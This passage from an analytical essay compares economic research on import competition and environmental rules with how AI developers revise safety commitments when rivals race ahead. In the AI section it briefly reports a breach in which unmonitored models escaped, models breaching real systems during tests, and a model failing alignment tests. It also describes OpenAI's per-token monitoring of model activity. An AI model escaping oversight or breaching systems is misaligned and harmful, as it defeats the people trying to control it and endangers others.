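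Autor and colleagues suggest that the American and European results differ because American industries have wider gaps between leaders and laggards. Companies close to their strongest competitors have a reason to innovate to get ahead, while those far behind may give up. Europe's trade with China was also more balanced, so the shock may have been milder. The method doesn't seem to explain the difference. Autor and colleagues still found less patenting when they used the removal of quotas to study American companies, although that test had only 495 observations and was less precise than their main results.

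The European finding is now in doubt. Campbell and Mau (2021), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in an important check of the patent results. After correcting them, they found no statistically significant relationship between Chinese competition and patents. They had earlier reported in FREE Policy Briefs that the results were sensitive to how researchers allowed for trends over time, and that the number of patents matched to companies shrank during the period. Bloom and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of the journal. The evidence that imports reduced American patenting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased European patenting.

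### Which firms cut back

The two American studies of how companies treated people conflict less than they seem to. McManus and Schaur found that small factories became more dangerous but found no clear effect at large ones, and Flammer studied only large companies listed on the stock market. Size is probably a proxy for the ability to survive import competition. McManus and Schaur had no data on productivity, so they used the number of workers as a rough guide to which factories were most likely to close.

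Autor and colleagues, who could measure financial strength directly, estimated that patenting fell more at companies that started out less productive, less profitable or deeper in debt, though only the split by capital per worker gave a statistically significant difference. At companies with little capital or low profits, patents fell even relative to sales and employment, so the decline was not only a result of those companies shrinking.

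The AI companies most like these sell neither the best model nor the cheapest. Anthropic and OpenAI more closely resemble the large companies in Flammer's study, at least while customers will pay extra for their models.

Strong companies can also escape import competition by making their products more distinctive. Autor and colleagues cite work by Hombert and Matray, who found that American companies with a large stock of past research suffered less from Chinese imports for this reason. Cutting research when competition begins may therefore make it harder to escape later.

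These findings don't show that a strong company will protect people who neither work for it nor buy from it. The closest evidence is the last row of Flammer's results, where large, profitable companies that were doing more for their employees and customers did almost nothing extra for society at large.

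## Whether AI developers have loosened safety commitments because of rivals

AI developers disclose too little about their safety budgets for anyone to repeat the tariff studies on these companies. They do publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the developer promises if a model has them. Developers usually give a reason when they revise these promises, so the revisions are some of the best evidence of how rivals affect safety decisions.

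Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these frameworks commonly include a promise to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of their promises depend on what other developers do, which Anthropic calls competitor-contingent commitments.

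### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It now tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" ability could open new routes. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

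The new version also covers the case in which another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons in its *Preparedness Framework* that this would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It may then lower the safeguards it requires, on the four conditions it summarised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

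1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the danger has changed.
2. It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions would restrain OpenAI least if the rival had published its model's weights, because few protections still work once a model has been downloaded. OpenAI could drop many of its own protections and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that attackers who already have a free model gain little from a second one.

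That argument works only if OpenAI's model is no more dangerous than the free one. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones at hacking, so weaker safeguards on OpenAI's newest model would give attackers capabilities they lack. The clause is more likely to loosen safeguards on OpenAI's older models, which also compete most directly with cheap Chinese models.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever its safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's careless release could affect a decision without any public announcement.

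The clause was still in the framework on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the April 2025 version to a new model. OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it would revise the framework, so the clause may change. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet California and European Union law. In it, OpenAI promises to hold back any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until it adds enough protection, and makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless.

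### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the protections were not ready. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic blames a collective action problem in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), meaning that everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

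Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to a race it expected, and its sales were growing fast at the time.

Williams and Freund describe another reason for the change. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a danger threshold would trigger expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that one had. Thin margins would strengthen that incentive, but it would exist even without rivals.

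The old promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, published in October 2024, widened the exception. It let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Anthropic made its promise depend on rivals before cheap Chinese models had taken much business from anyone. Chinese open models handled only about 1% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024, and DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 2025.

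Williams and Freund point out that the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy reversed the default. Anthropic used to promise strong future protections that it could weaken if rivals were careless. Now it promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. For example, it no longer commits to security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models' weights, and only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It kept its existing protections, including filters against weapons requests, so the change reduced its promised future spending but not its current spending.

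### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. Appendix A of version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out three scenarios in which the company's duties depend on its competitors.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
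| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

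A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Only the promise to copy better protections applies to models below this threshold.

The table leaves a gap when a careless rival is close behind. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, a careful American company is two months behind, and a Chinese company with weak safeguards is five months behind. Anthropic isn't the clear leader, because the American company is too close. Its promise to match careful competitors applies only when every competitor near that level is careful. If five months counts as "soon", that promise wouldn't apply either, and Anthropic wouldn't have to delay. If five months doesn't count, Anthropic would have to match the American company's protections before going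 ahead.

Anthropic does not define "soon" in the appendix, and it warns that it will often have to use its judgement. In April it clarified that it would also strongly consider pausing in cases the table leaves out. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision. It must also publish a report, with some redactions, comparing its models and protections with competitors'. Outsiders could then check which rivals it had in mind.

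Anthropic's promise about what it will do when it is in the lead resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading developer takes less care as its lead shrinks. A foreign developer could shrink that lead by making its models more capable, but not by selling a weaker model at a lower price.

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some protections do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others followed. Semafor reported that a year later the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

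### Which rivals the developers mean

OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", and Anthropic's policy to "competitors". Neither refers to price or nationality. In both, a rival matters because it has a dangerous model and weak protections, and that rival could be American. The Future of Life Institute graded the American company xAI below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba on safety, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one another's closest competitors in ability.

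Anthropic does acknowledge commercial pressure when describing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It says the goals require different parts of the company to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic published the list partly to make that work harder to neglect. This is close to the fourth link in the argument about cheap models, although any competitor could create that pressure, including an American one with expensive models.

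When developers discuss foreign rivals, they talk about ability, as Anthropic did in its *2028* paper. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability would soon spread beyond the leading American labs, and gave this as a reason to give defenders wider access to protective tools. In that case, the prospect of new rivals led to a proposal for more safety work.

Public documents are weak evidence of why a company loosened a safety commitment. A company can respectably say that its competitors are less careful, but it would be unlikely to announce that it cut safety work because customers had switched to something cheaper. It is also hard to judge from outside whether safety work has been cut, as a reorganisation at OpenAI shows. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed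 this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, staff who moved to other teams may have kept doing the same work.

### What they did while cheap models spread

Use of cheap Chinese models surged in the summer of 2026. If these models quickly made leading developers less careful, signs of it should have started to appear in the following months. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted larger delays and higher safety costs.

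In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other research. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

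OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. It adds roughly 20% to the computing used for that work.

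Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the computing overhead of OpenAI's monitoring as "a fifth of the machine", but the 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used 30% of OpenAI's computers, monitoring would add about 6% to the total, still much more than the 1% that Anthropic's redesigned filters add. If developers extend such monitoring to the agents their customers run, a rival that skips it could have a significant cost advantage, and developers would be more tempted to cut safety work than they were when filters were the main safety expense per query.

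OpenAI then delayed its main product. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month longer for an upgrade. Even a month is costly if, as Dean Ball argued, a new model earns good margins for only a few months.

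On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The training delay is a commercial sacrifice that Anthropic made without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though it may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

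Both companies also gave outsiders more information. In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour, starting with six cases, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), though it can ask them to delay publication. Giving outsiders this information costs far less than delaying a model, but it makes it harder for a company to cut safety work unnoticed.

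### Incidents, lawsuits and laws

This doesn't prove that cheap rivals had no effect, because other pressures were raising safety spending at the same time. The largest was the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI named that incident and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons for the August changes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also told reporters that the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as models improved, not just a reaction to the break-in. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

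The break-in also exposed a gap in earlier safety work, since OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the models that escaped. Some of the new spending therefore made up for work that OpenAI might have done sooner. Haste could have contributed to the gap, but Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed it to the company underestimating what the models could do.

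Lawsuits fit the timing less well, because OpenAI had already paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before California sued it on 16 November over the break-in (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). But OpenAI may have expected to be sued, and a lawsuit increases what a developer saves by preventing the next accident. State laws that require published frameworks and incident reports were also arriving, and they give developers more to lose by breaking a promise.

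Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay, so it is the better evidence that a leading developer will accept delays while cheap rivals spread. But Anthropic had other reasons to act. It wants governments to set common rules, and it can argue for them more convincingly after slowing down itself. OpenAI has a similar interest. In October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it called for collective action among leading labs, backed by government measures that change their incentives. It later described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

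The two companies still believe that rivals limit how careful they can be, but they were more careful in 2026. They might have delayed longer if nobody had been catching up. Testing this would require a comparison like the ones in the tariff studies, but hardly any developers are similar enough to compare, and all of them faced Kimi K3 at the same time.

### Whether the promises were ever strong

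Many critics thought these promises were weak before anyone loosened them. When OpenAI added its clause in 2025, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, wrote in a LinkedIn message that competitive pressure governed its decisions and that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this and other objections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models it has trained further. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the word "frontier" gave companies too much discretion. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

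Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The revision loosened this rule by allowing OpenAI to release a model rated "high" with adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, though the clause about careless rivals drew much of the criticism.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a review by the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman, raised the more technical objection that OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A developer under pressure could leave the wording of such a commitment unchanged but accept weaker evidence of having met it.

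Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy, and noted that the escape clause made the promise conditional. They preferred an honest, weaker policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. They still thought the old promise had some value, because Anthropic would have faced public criticism and perhaps regulators for breaking it. They also feared that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

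If these critics are right, the revisions are poor evidence that rivals of any kind made companies less careful, because a company that drops a promise it would never have kept has not changed its behaviour. The pauses of 2026 would be better evidence of what a company was willing to give up.

Those pauses also came from the two developers least threatened by cheap models. Mid-market companies such as Mistral and xAI face more of that threat and have made fewer commitments that outsiders can check.

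## Whether strict environmental rules moved production abroad

The tariff studies tested for incentive erosion. Economists have also looked for leakage in data since the 1970s, mostly American data on pollutants that harm people near the factory, such as smog, soot and lead.

### Two ideas about pollution havens

*Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness* (Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor, 2013) separates two ideas that people often confuse. The pollution haven effect occurs when a tighter rule raises costs for a country's own producers and they lose sales to foreign rivals, so the country exports less of the regulated goods or imports more. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that when countries lower their trade barriers, dirty industry moves to poor countries because their rules are lax.

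Strict rules can push some production abroad (the pollution haven effect) even if freer trade doesn't shift dirty industry to countries with lax rules (the pollution haven hypothesis). Suppose strict rules add 2% to the cost of making steel in a rich country, and its steelworks lose some sales as a result. If better equipment and skilled workers still make steel 10% cheaper to produce there than in a poor country without rules, freer trade would shift steelmaking towards the rich country. Even if dirty industry did move to poor countries, the reason might be low wages rather than lax rules.

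The evidence that strict environmental rules moved production abroad is weak. Cherniwchan studied American plants after the North American Free Trade Agreement cut tariffs in the 1990s and found that they released less soot, lead and toxic chemicals. The plants had changed how they worked, and there was no sign that they had sent their polluting work abroad. Gutiérrez and Teshima found much the same at Mexican plants.

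The pollution haven effect matters more to a government considering a tighter rule, because it describes what happens when the rule changes and trade barriers stay the same.

### Why early studies found so little

By the mid-1990s, complying with federal environmental rules cost the United States more than $125 billion a year, or about 2.1% of GDP, according to government estimates cited in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995). Jaffe and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that these costs had not appreciably changed patterns of trade. Some researchers even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

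Many of these researchers measured how strict an industry's rules were by its spending on pollution control as a share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials). Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, showed how this measure can hide the effect of strict rules on trade.

Suppose an industry has two halves of equal size. The dirty half spends 10% of its value added on pollution control and the clean half 2%, so the industry spends 6%. A new rule raises these figures to 15% and 3%. The dirty half closes and imports replace its products, leaving only the clean half, so the industry now spends 3%. A researcher would see pollution costs fall by half while imports rose, and might conclude that strict rules keep imports out.

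Foreign conditions can mislead researchers in the same way. If foreign producers are unusually good at making something, the most polluting part of that industry may have left the United States before any rule changed. The industry then has high imports and low pollution costs. And if Mexico tightens its rules, polluting production may return to the United States, which raises American pollution costs as imports fall.

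Levinson and Taylor followed the same industries over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between them. They also looked for changes in strictness that had nothing to do with foreign competition. States set much of US environmental policy, and industries cluster in different states. If incomes rise in the states where paper mills cluster, voters there may demand cleaner air, and the mills will face stricter rules regardless of foreign competition. Levinson and Taylor therefore used state incomes, and the pollution that other industries released in the same states, to predict each industry's pollution-control costs. This method would fail if one industry mattered so much to a state that its fortunes changed the state's rules, so they also tested their results without the states where that seemed likely.

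They applied this to trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. A 1% rise in an industry's pollution costs increased net imports (imports minus exports) from Mexico by 0.4% and from Canada by 0.6%. Without the correction for strictness, the estimates were 0.2% for Mexico and 0.4% for Canada.

Pollution costs as a share of value added roughly doubled for the average industry over those years. Levinson and Taylor estimate that this increase raised net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the growth in trade. The rules therefore had a measurable effect, but most of the growth in trade had other causes. The effect was larger for Canada than for Mexico, so production does not appear to have shifted mainly to the poorer neighbour.

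### Strict counties and lax counties

The Clean Air Act created something close to an experiment for economists. Under amendments passed in 1970, the federal government classifies every American county each year for four pollutants: carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and airborne particles. If a county's air fails the standard for one of them, plants that emit it must install state-of-the-art controls when they expand. Since 1977 they have also had to offset any new emissions with cuts elsewhere in the county. Similar plants in counties that pass face much lighter rules.

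*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) used 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987 to compare polluting plants in counties with strict rules and counties with lax rules. It used non-polluting plants in the same county to account for local slumps, which would have hurt both types of plant. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs (about 3.4% of manufacturing employment), $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the lax ones.

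These estimates are imprecise. The range for jobs runs from about 118,000 to 1.07 million, and the ranges for capital and output include zero.

Greenstone's method also can't measure how much of this activity left the country. If a plant with 500 workers moves from a strict county to a lax one, the strict county loses 500 jobs and the lax one gains 500. The gap between them widens by 1,000, although the country has lost none. The estimate could therefore be as much as twice the strict counties' true loss, even if no jobs went abroad. Greenstone doubted that all the plants had moved within America. Counties often change status, so a company that moved to a lax county might soon face strict rules again, and steelworks and paper mills are expensive to rebuild anywhere.

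*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna 2010) used confidential government data on American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 to test whether a company expanded its foreign operations in an industry after more of its American plants in that industry came under the strict county rules. In polluting industries, the rules raised the companies' output abroad by 9% and the assets they held there by 5.3%.

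Because most of these companies' assets were in America, the increase in their foreign assets looks larger as a percentage of foreign assets than of domestic ones. Hanna's 2006 working paper puts it at about 0.6% of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries. Larger companies accounted for most of the increase. The expansion was mainly in countries where the companies already operated, and the share of their investment going to poorer countries did not rise. Their foreign subsidiaries may have sent more goods back to the United States, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

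A uniform national rule could push more production abroad than Hanna found, since some companies escaped the strict counties by moving within America. The effect on manufacturers in general is probably smaller, because Hanna studied multinationals, which are the companies best able to produce abroad.

### Why most factories stayed

Most explanations for these small effects begin with the low cost of complying with the rules. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2004) found in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* that the average American industry spent about 1% as much on running pollution controls as on materials. A company is unlikely to move production abroad to avoid that cost when wages, roads and the distance to customers matter far more.

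Ederington and colleagues found little support for the explanation that strict rules moved little production abroad because pollution costs were small. If that were the main reason, industries with large pollution costs should have responded more strongly when those costs rose. If anything, they responded less. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how easily each industry could move, because the heaviest polluters also tended to be the least mobile.

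Using data on 382 industries between 1978 and 1992, Ederington and colleagues considered three things that hold an industry in place. Transport costs keep cement works near their customers, expensive buildings keep paper mills where they are, and carpet makers gain from staying near one another. The cost of buildings mattered most, and it was the only factor with a statistically significant effect when they tested all three together.

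| Comparison | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise by 10% |
|---|---|
| All industries, trade with all countries | 0.4%, not statistically significant |
| All industries, trade with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | about 2% |
| Least mobile industries | 0.4% |
| Industries of typical mobility | about 2% |
| Most mobile industries | 3.2% |

Even the last figure implies a modest effect. Net imports averaged about 5% of an industry's shipments. If pollution costs doubled in one of the most mobile industries, net imports would rise to about 6.6% of shipments, assuming the estimate holds for so large a change.

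The table also helps explain why early studies missed the effect. Most of the world's trade is between rich countries with similar rules, and Ederington and colleagues found no clear effect on American trade with other OECD members. Companies may also expect differences in rules to be temporary, which makes it unwise to choose a factory's location based on them.

The cost of building a new plant can keep production where it is, even when moving would cut pollution costs. Suppose a plant could save $8 million a year in pollution costs by moving abroad, but a replacement would cost $500 million. The savings would take more than 60 years to cover the cost of the move. The owner would do better to keep the plant until it wears out and then choose where to build the next one. Production may therefore move abroad slowly, and a study covering five or ten years could miss some of the shift. Older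 plants also often escape the strictest rules until they expand or modernise, which gives their owners another reason to leave them as they are.

Some costs of regulation don't appear in a company's pollution budget. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* reports that stricter air rules reduced productivity, meaning output from the same workers, machines and materials, by about 2.6% at polluting plants that survived. After corrections for price changes and plant closures, the fall was 4.8%, which cost manufacturers about $21 billion a year, or 8.8% of their profits. Hanna calculated that compliance costs of 2% of production costs equalled about 12% of a multinational's profits. Managers may therefore have good reason to complain about a rule that adds only 2% to costs, even if they never move a factory.

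Whether a rule moves production abroad also depends on what it regulates. In the policy brief *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014) point out that a limit on car exhaust applies to every car sold in the country. A carmaker cannot avoid the limit by moving, because its imported cars must meet it too. The Clean Air Act's county rules apply to factories, so a company can avoid them by making the same goods somewhere else.

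### When battery recycling moved to Mexico

Recycling old car batteries has few of the features that keep an industry in place, since both the batteries and the lead recovered from them are easy to ship. It can also release a lot of lead into the air, which harms unborn babies and young children in particular. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) traced what happened to this industry when the United States tightened its rules.

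In January 2009 the United States cut the amount of lead it allowed in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Lead in the air fell by about 44% near the American plants that had exceeded the new limit, most of which recycled batteries. Some plants cleaned up and others closed. Ten of the 15 battery recyclers operating in 2007 were still open at the end of 2014, and American output of recycled lead fell by 13%.

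Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008. They began to climb within months of the new limit and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican battery recyclers grew by 62% between 2003 and 2008. Over the next five years it grew by 243%, while the average for comparable metal industries fell slightly.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the harm by comparing babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They compared mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, so that differences between hospitals would not distort the result. After 2009, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by 2 percentage points more near the plants than farther out. It had been 9.5% before.

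Poorer families bore this harm. In hospitals run by the health ministry, which mainly serve people outside Mexico's social security system, the share of small babies rose by 4.8 percentage points from 12.8%. Tanaka and colleagues found no clear effect on mothers who used private hospitals or other public ones.

The evidence has gaps. Mexico did not systematically measure lead in the air outside its capital, so nobody can confirm that it rose near the plants. The harm also appeared immediately in 2009 and then stayed level or eased slightly, while battery exports grew over several years. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that press coverage and public pressure in Mexico may explain some of the easing. But the exports, the growth of the recyclers and the births all changed after the American limit did, and I know of no other explanation that fits all three.

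Even so, the study does not show that the American rule did more harm than good, because Tanaka and colleagues did not measure the benefit to babies near the American plants. Earlier studies imply that this benefit was small, but they were not specifically about lead in the air, and the people living near the American plants were also poor. Without a measure of the benefit, nobody can calculate a leakage rate for the rule.

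The cost of complying doesn't seem large enough to explain the move. One estimate was $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants combined. The industry recovered about a million tonnes of lead a year, so the cost was roughly $10 a tonne, while lead sold for well over $1,000 a tonne. Either the estimate was too low, or the cost fell heavily on a few old plants that were expensive to enclose and filter.

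American law was another reason the batteries went to Mexico. The United States has not ratified the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, and has agreements to export such waste only to Canada and Mexico. The American company Johnson Controls had already built a plant in Mexico in 2004 that could recycle the batteries.

Mexico did eventually respond, with a limit on emissions from lead recyclers that took effect in January 2015.

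### How much of America's clean-up was relocation

The World Bank wrote in 2020 that falling trade costs and tighter rules could drive polluters to developing countries, "but this has not happened". Tanaka and colleagues presented their study as a counterexample. For manufacturing as a whole, the evidence largely supports the World Bank's view.

A country's factories can pollute less by using cleaner production methods or by shifting to goods that pollute less to make. Moving production abroad can explain only the shift in goods. In *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing*, Levinson calculated that pollution from American manufacturers fell by about 60% over 30 years while their output rose by 70%, so pollution per unit of output fell by about three quarters. Most of the decline came from changes in technology, and a smaller part came from changes in the mix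 of goods.

In *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (working paper 2015, journal article 2018), Shapiro and Walker examined how much trade, regulation, productivity and consumer tastes contributed to the decline. They attributed it mainly to stricter regulation and little of it to trade. If they are right, the rules reduced pollution mostly by making American factories cleaner and much less by driving production abroad.

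Levinson and Taylor found that American manufacturing had shifted towards less polluting industries since 1974, though they could not say how much of the shift environmental rules had caused.

*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), found that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, and can affect where companies put their plants. The damage is concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and is small compared with general trends in production. In their policy brief, Dechezleprêtre and Sato add that jobs are more likely to move within a country than across a border. They also put the health benefits of the Clean Air Act at around 100 times its employment costs.

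The main weakness of this evidence is its age. The data in the American trade and investment studies end between 1986 and 1999, before China joined the World Trade Organization and became a major supplier of manufactured goods. Ederington and colleagues found larger effects on trade with poorer countries, so the same rules might move more production today. Dechezleprêtre and Sato also warn that the effects could grow if some countries tighten their rules much faster than others. The battery study is the most recent of the detailed studies and found the clearest relocation, but Tanaka and colleagues chose that case partly because the rule changed so sharply.

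### Whether strict rules pay for themselves

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more competitive by pushing them to find cleaner and cheaper methods they would otherwise have missed. This puzzled economists, because a company should not need a law to make it adopt methods that save money. Defenders of Porter's idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, reply that managers may avoid changes that benefit the company but require more effort from them. They also argue that companies do too little research because rivals can copy the results, so a rule that forces every company to do research can leave the whole industry better off.

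Later research supports the first half of Porter's argument. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found ample evidence that environmental rules lead companies to develop cleaner technology and do less research on polluting technology. Europe's carbon market, for example, raised low-carbon innovation at regulated companies by about 30%, according to research cited in the OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*.

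The evidence does not seem to support the second half of Porter's argument, that savings from new technology cover what regulated companies spend to follow the rules. Greenstone concluded from the county data that the rules were neither free nor beneficial for the plants that had to follow them. Early studies sometimes found that industries with high pollution costs exported more. Levinson and Taylor think flaws in those studies explain this result better than Porter's argument does.

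Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that low-carbon inventions give other inventors more to build on than the polluting technologies they replace. A strict rule that leads to such inventions could therefore benefit an economy even when the companies that pay for it don't benefit.

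## How large carbon leakage has been

Nobody can calculate a leakage rate for the American lead limit, but carbon dioxide is easier to add up, since a tonne does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Economists can set the rise abroad directly against the cut at home:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the rule's reach ÷ cut in emissions inside it

If a carbon tax leads a country's factories to emit 100 tonnes less and foreign factories to emit 20 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 20% and world emissions fall by 80 tonnes. At a rate of 100%, world emissions don't change, and above 100% they rise. The rate is negative if the tax also reduces foreign emissions.

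The leakage rate depends on how the factories cut their emissions. Suppose 70 of the 100 tonnes came from better equipment and 30 from lost orders. If foreign factories fill those orders and emit 1.5 times as much carbon per unit, their emissions rise by 45 tonnes and the rate is 45%. If the whole cut had come from better equipment, no orders would have moved abroad and the rate would be zero.

Most of the evidence comes from the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 and now covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The EU caps total emissions from power stations and large factories and issues permits up to that cap. Companies can buy and sell permits, and each year they must hand in enough to cover their emissions.

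### How emissions move

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of these systems around the world and classifies the ways a carbon price can change emissions elsewhere.

The most familiar cause of carbon leakage is lost competitiveness. A carbon price makes European steel more expensive, so some buyers order from Turkey or India instead. Over time, companies may also build new plants outside Europe. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, adds that companies that buy steel or electricity also face higher costs and may lose customers, even if they need no permits themselves.

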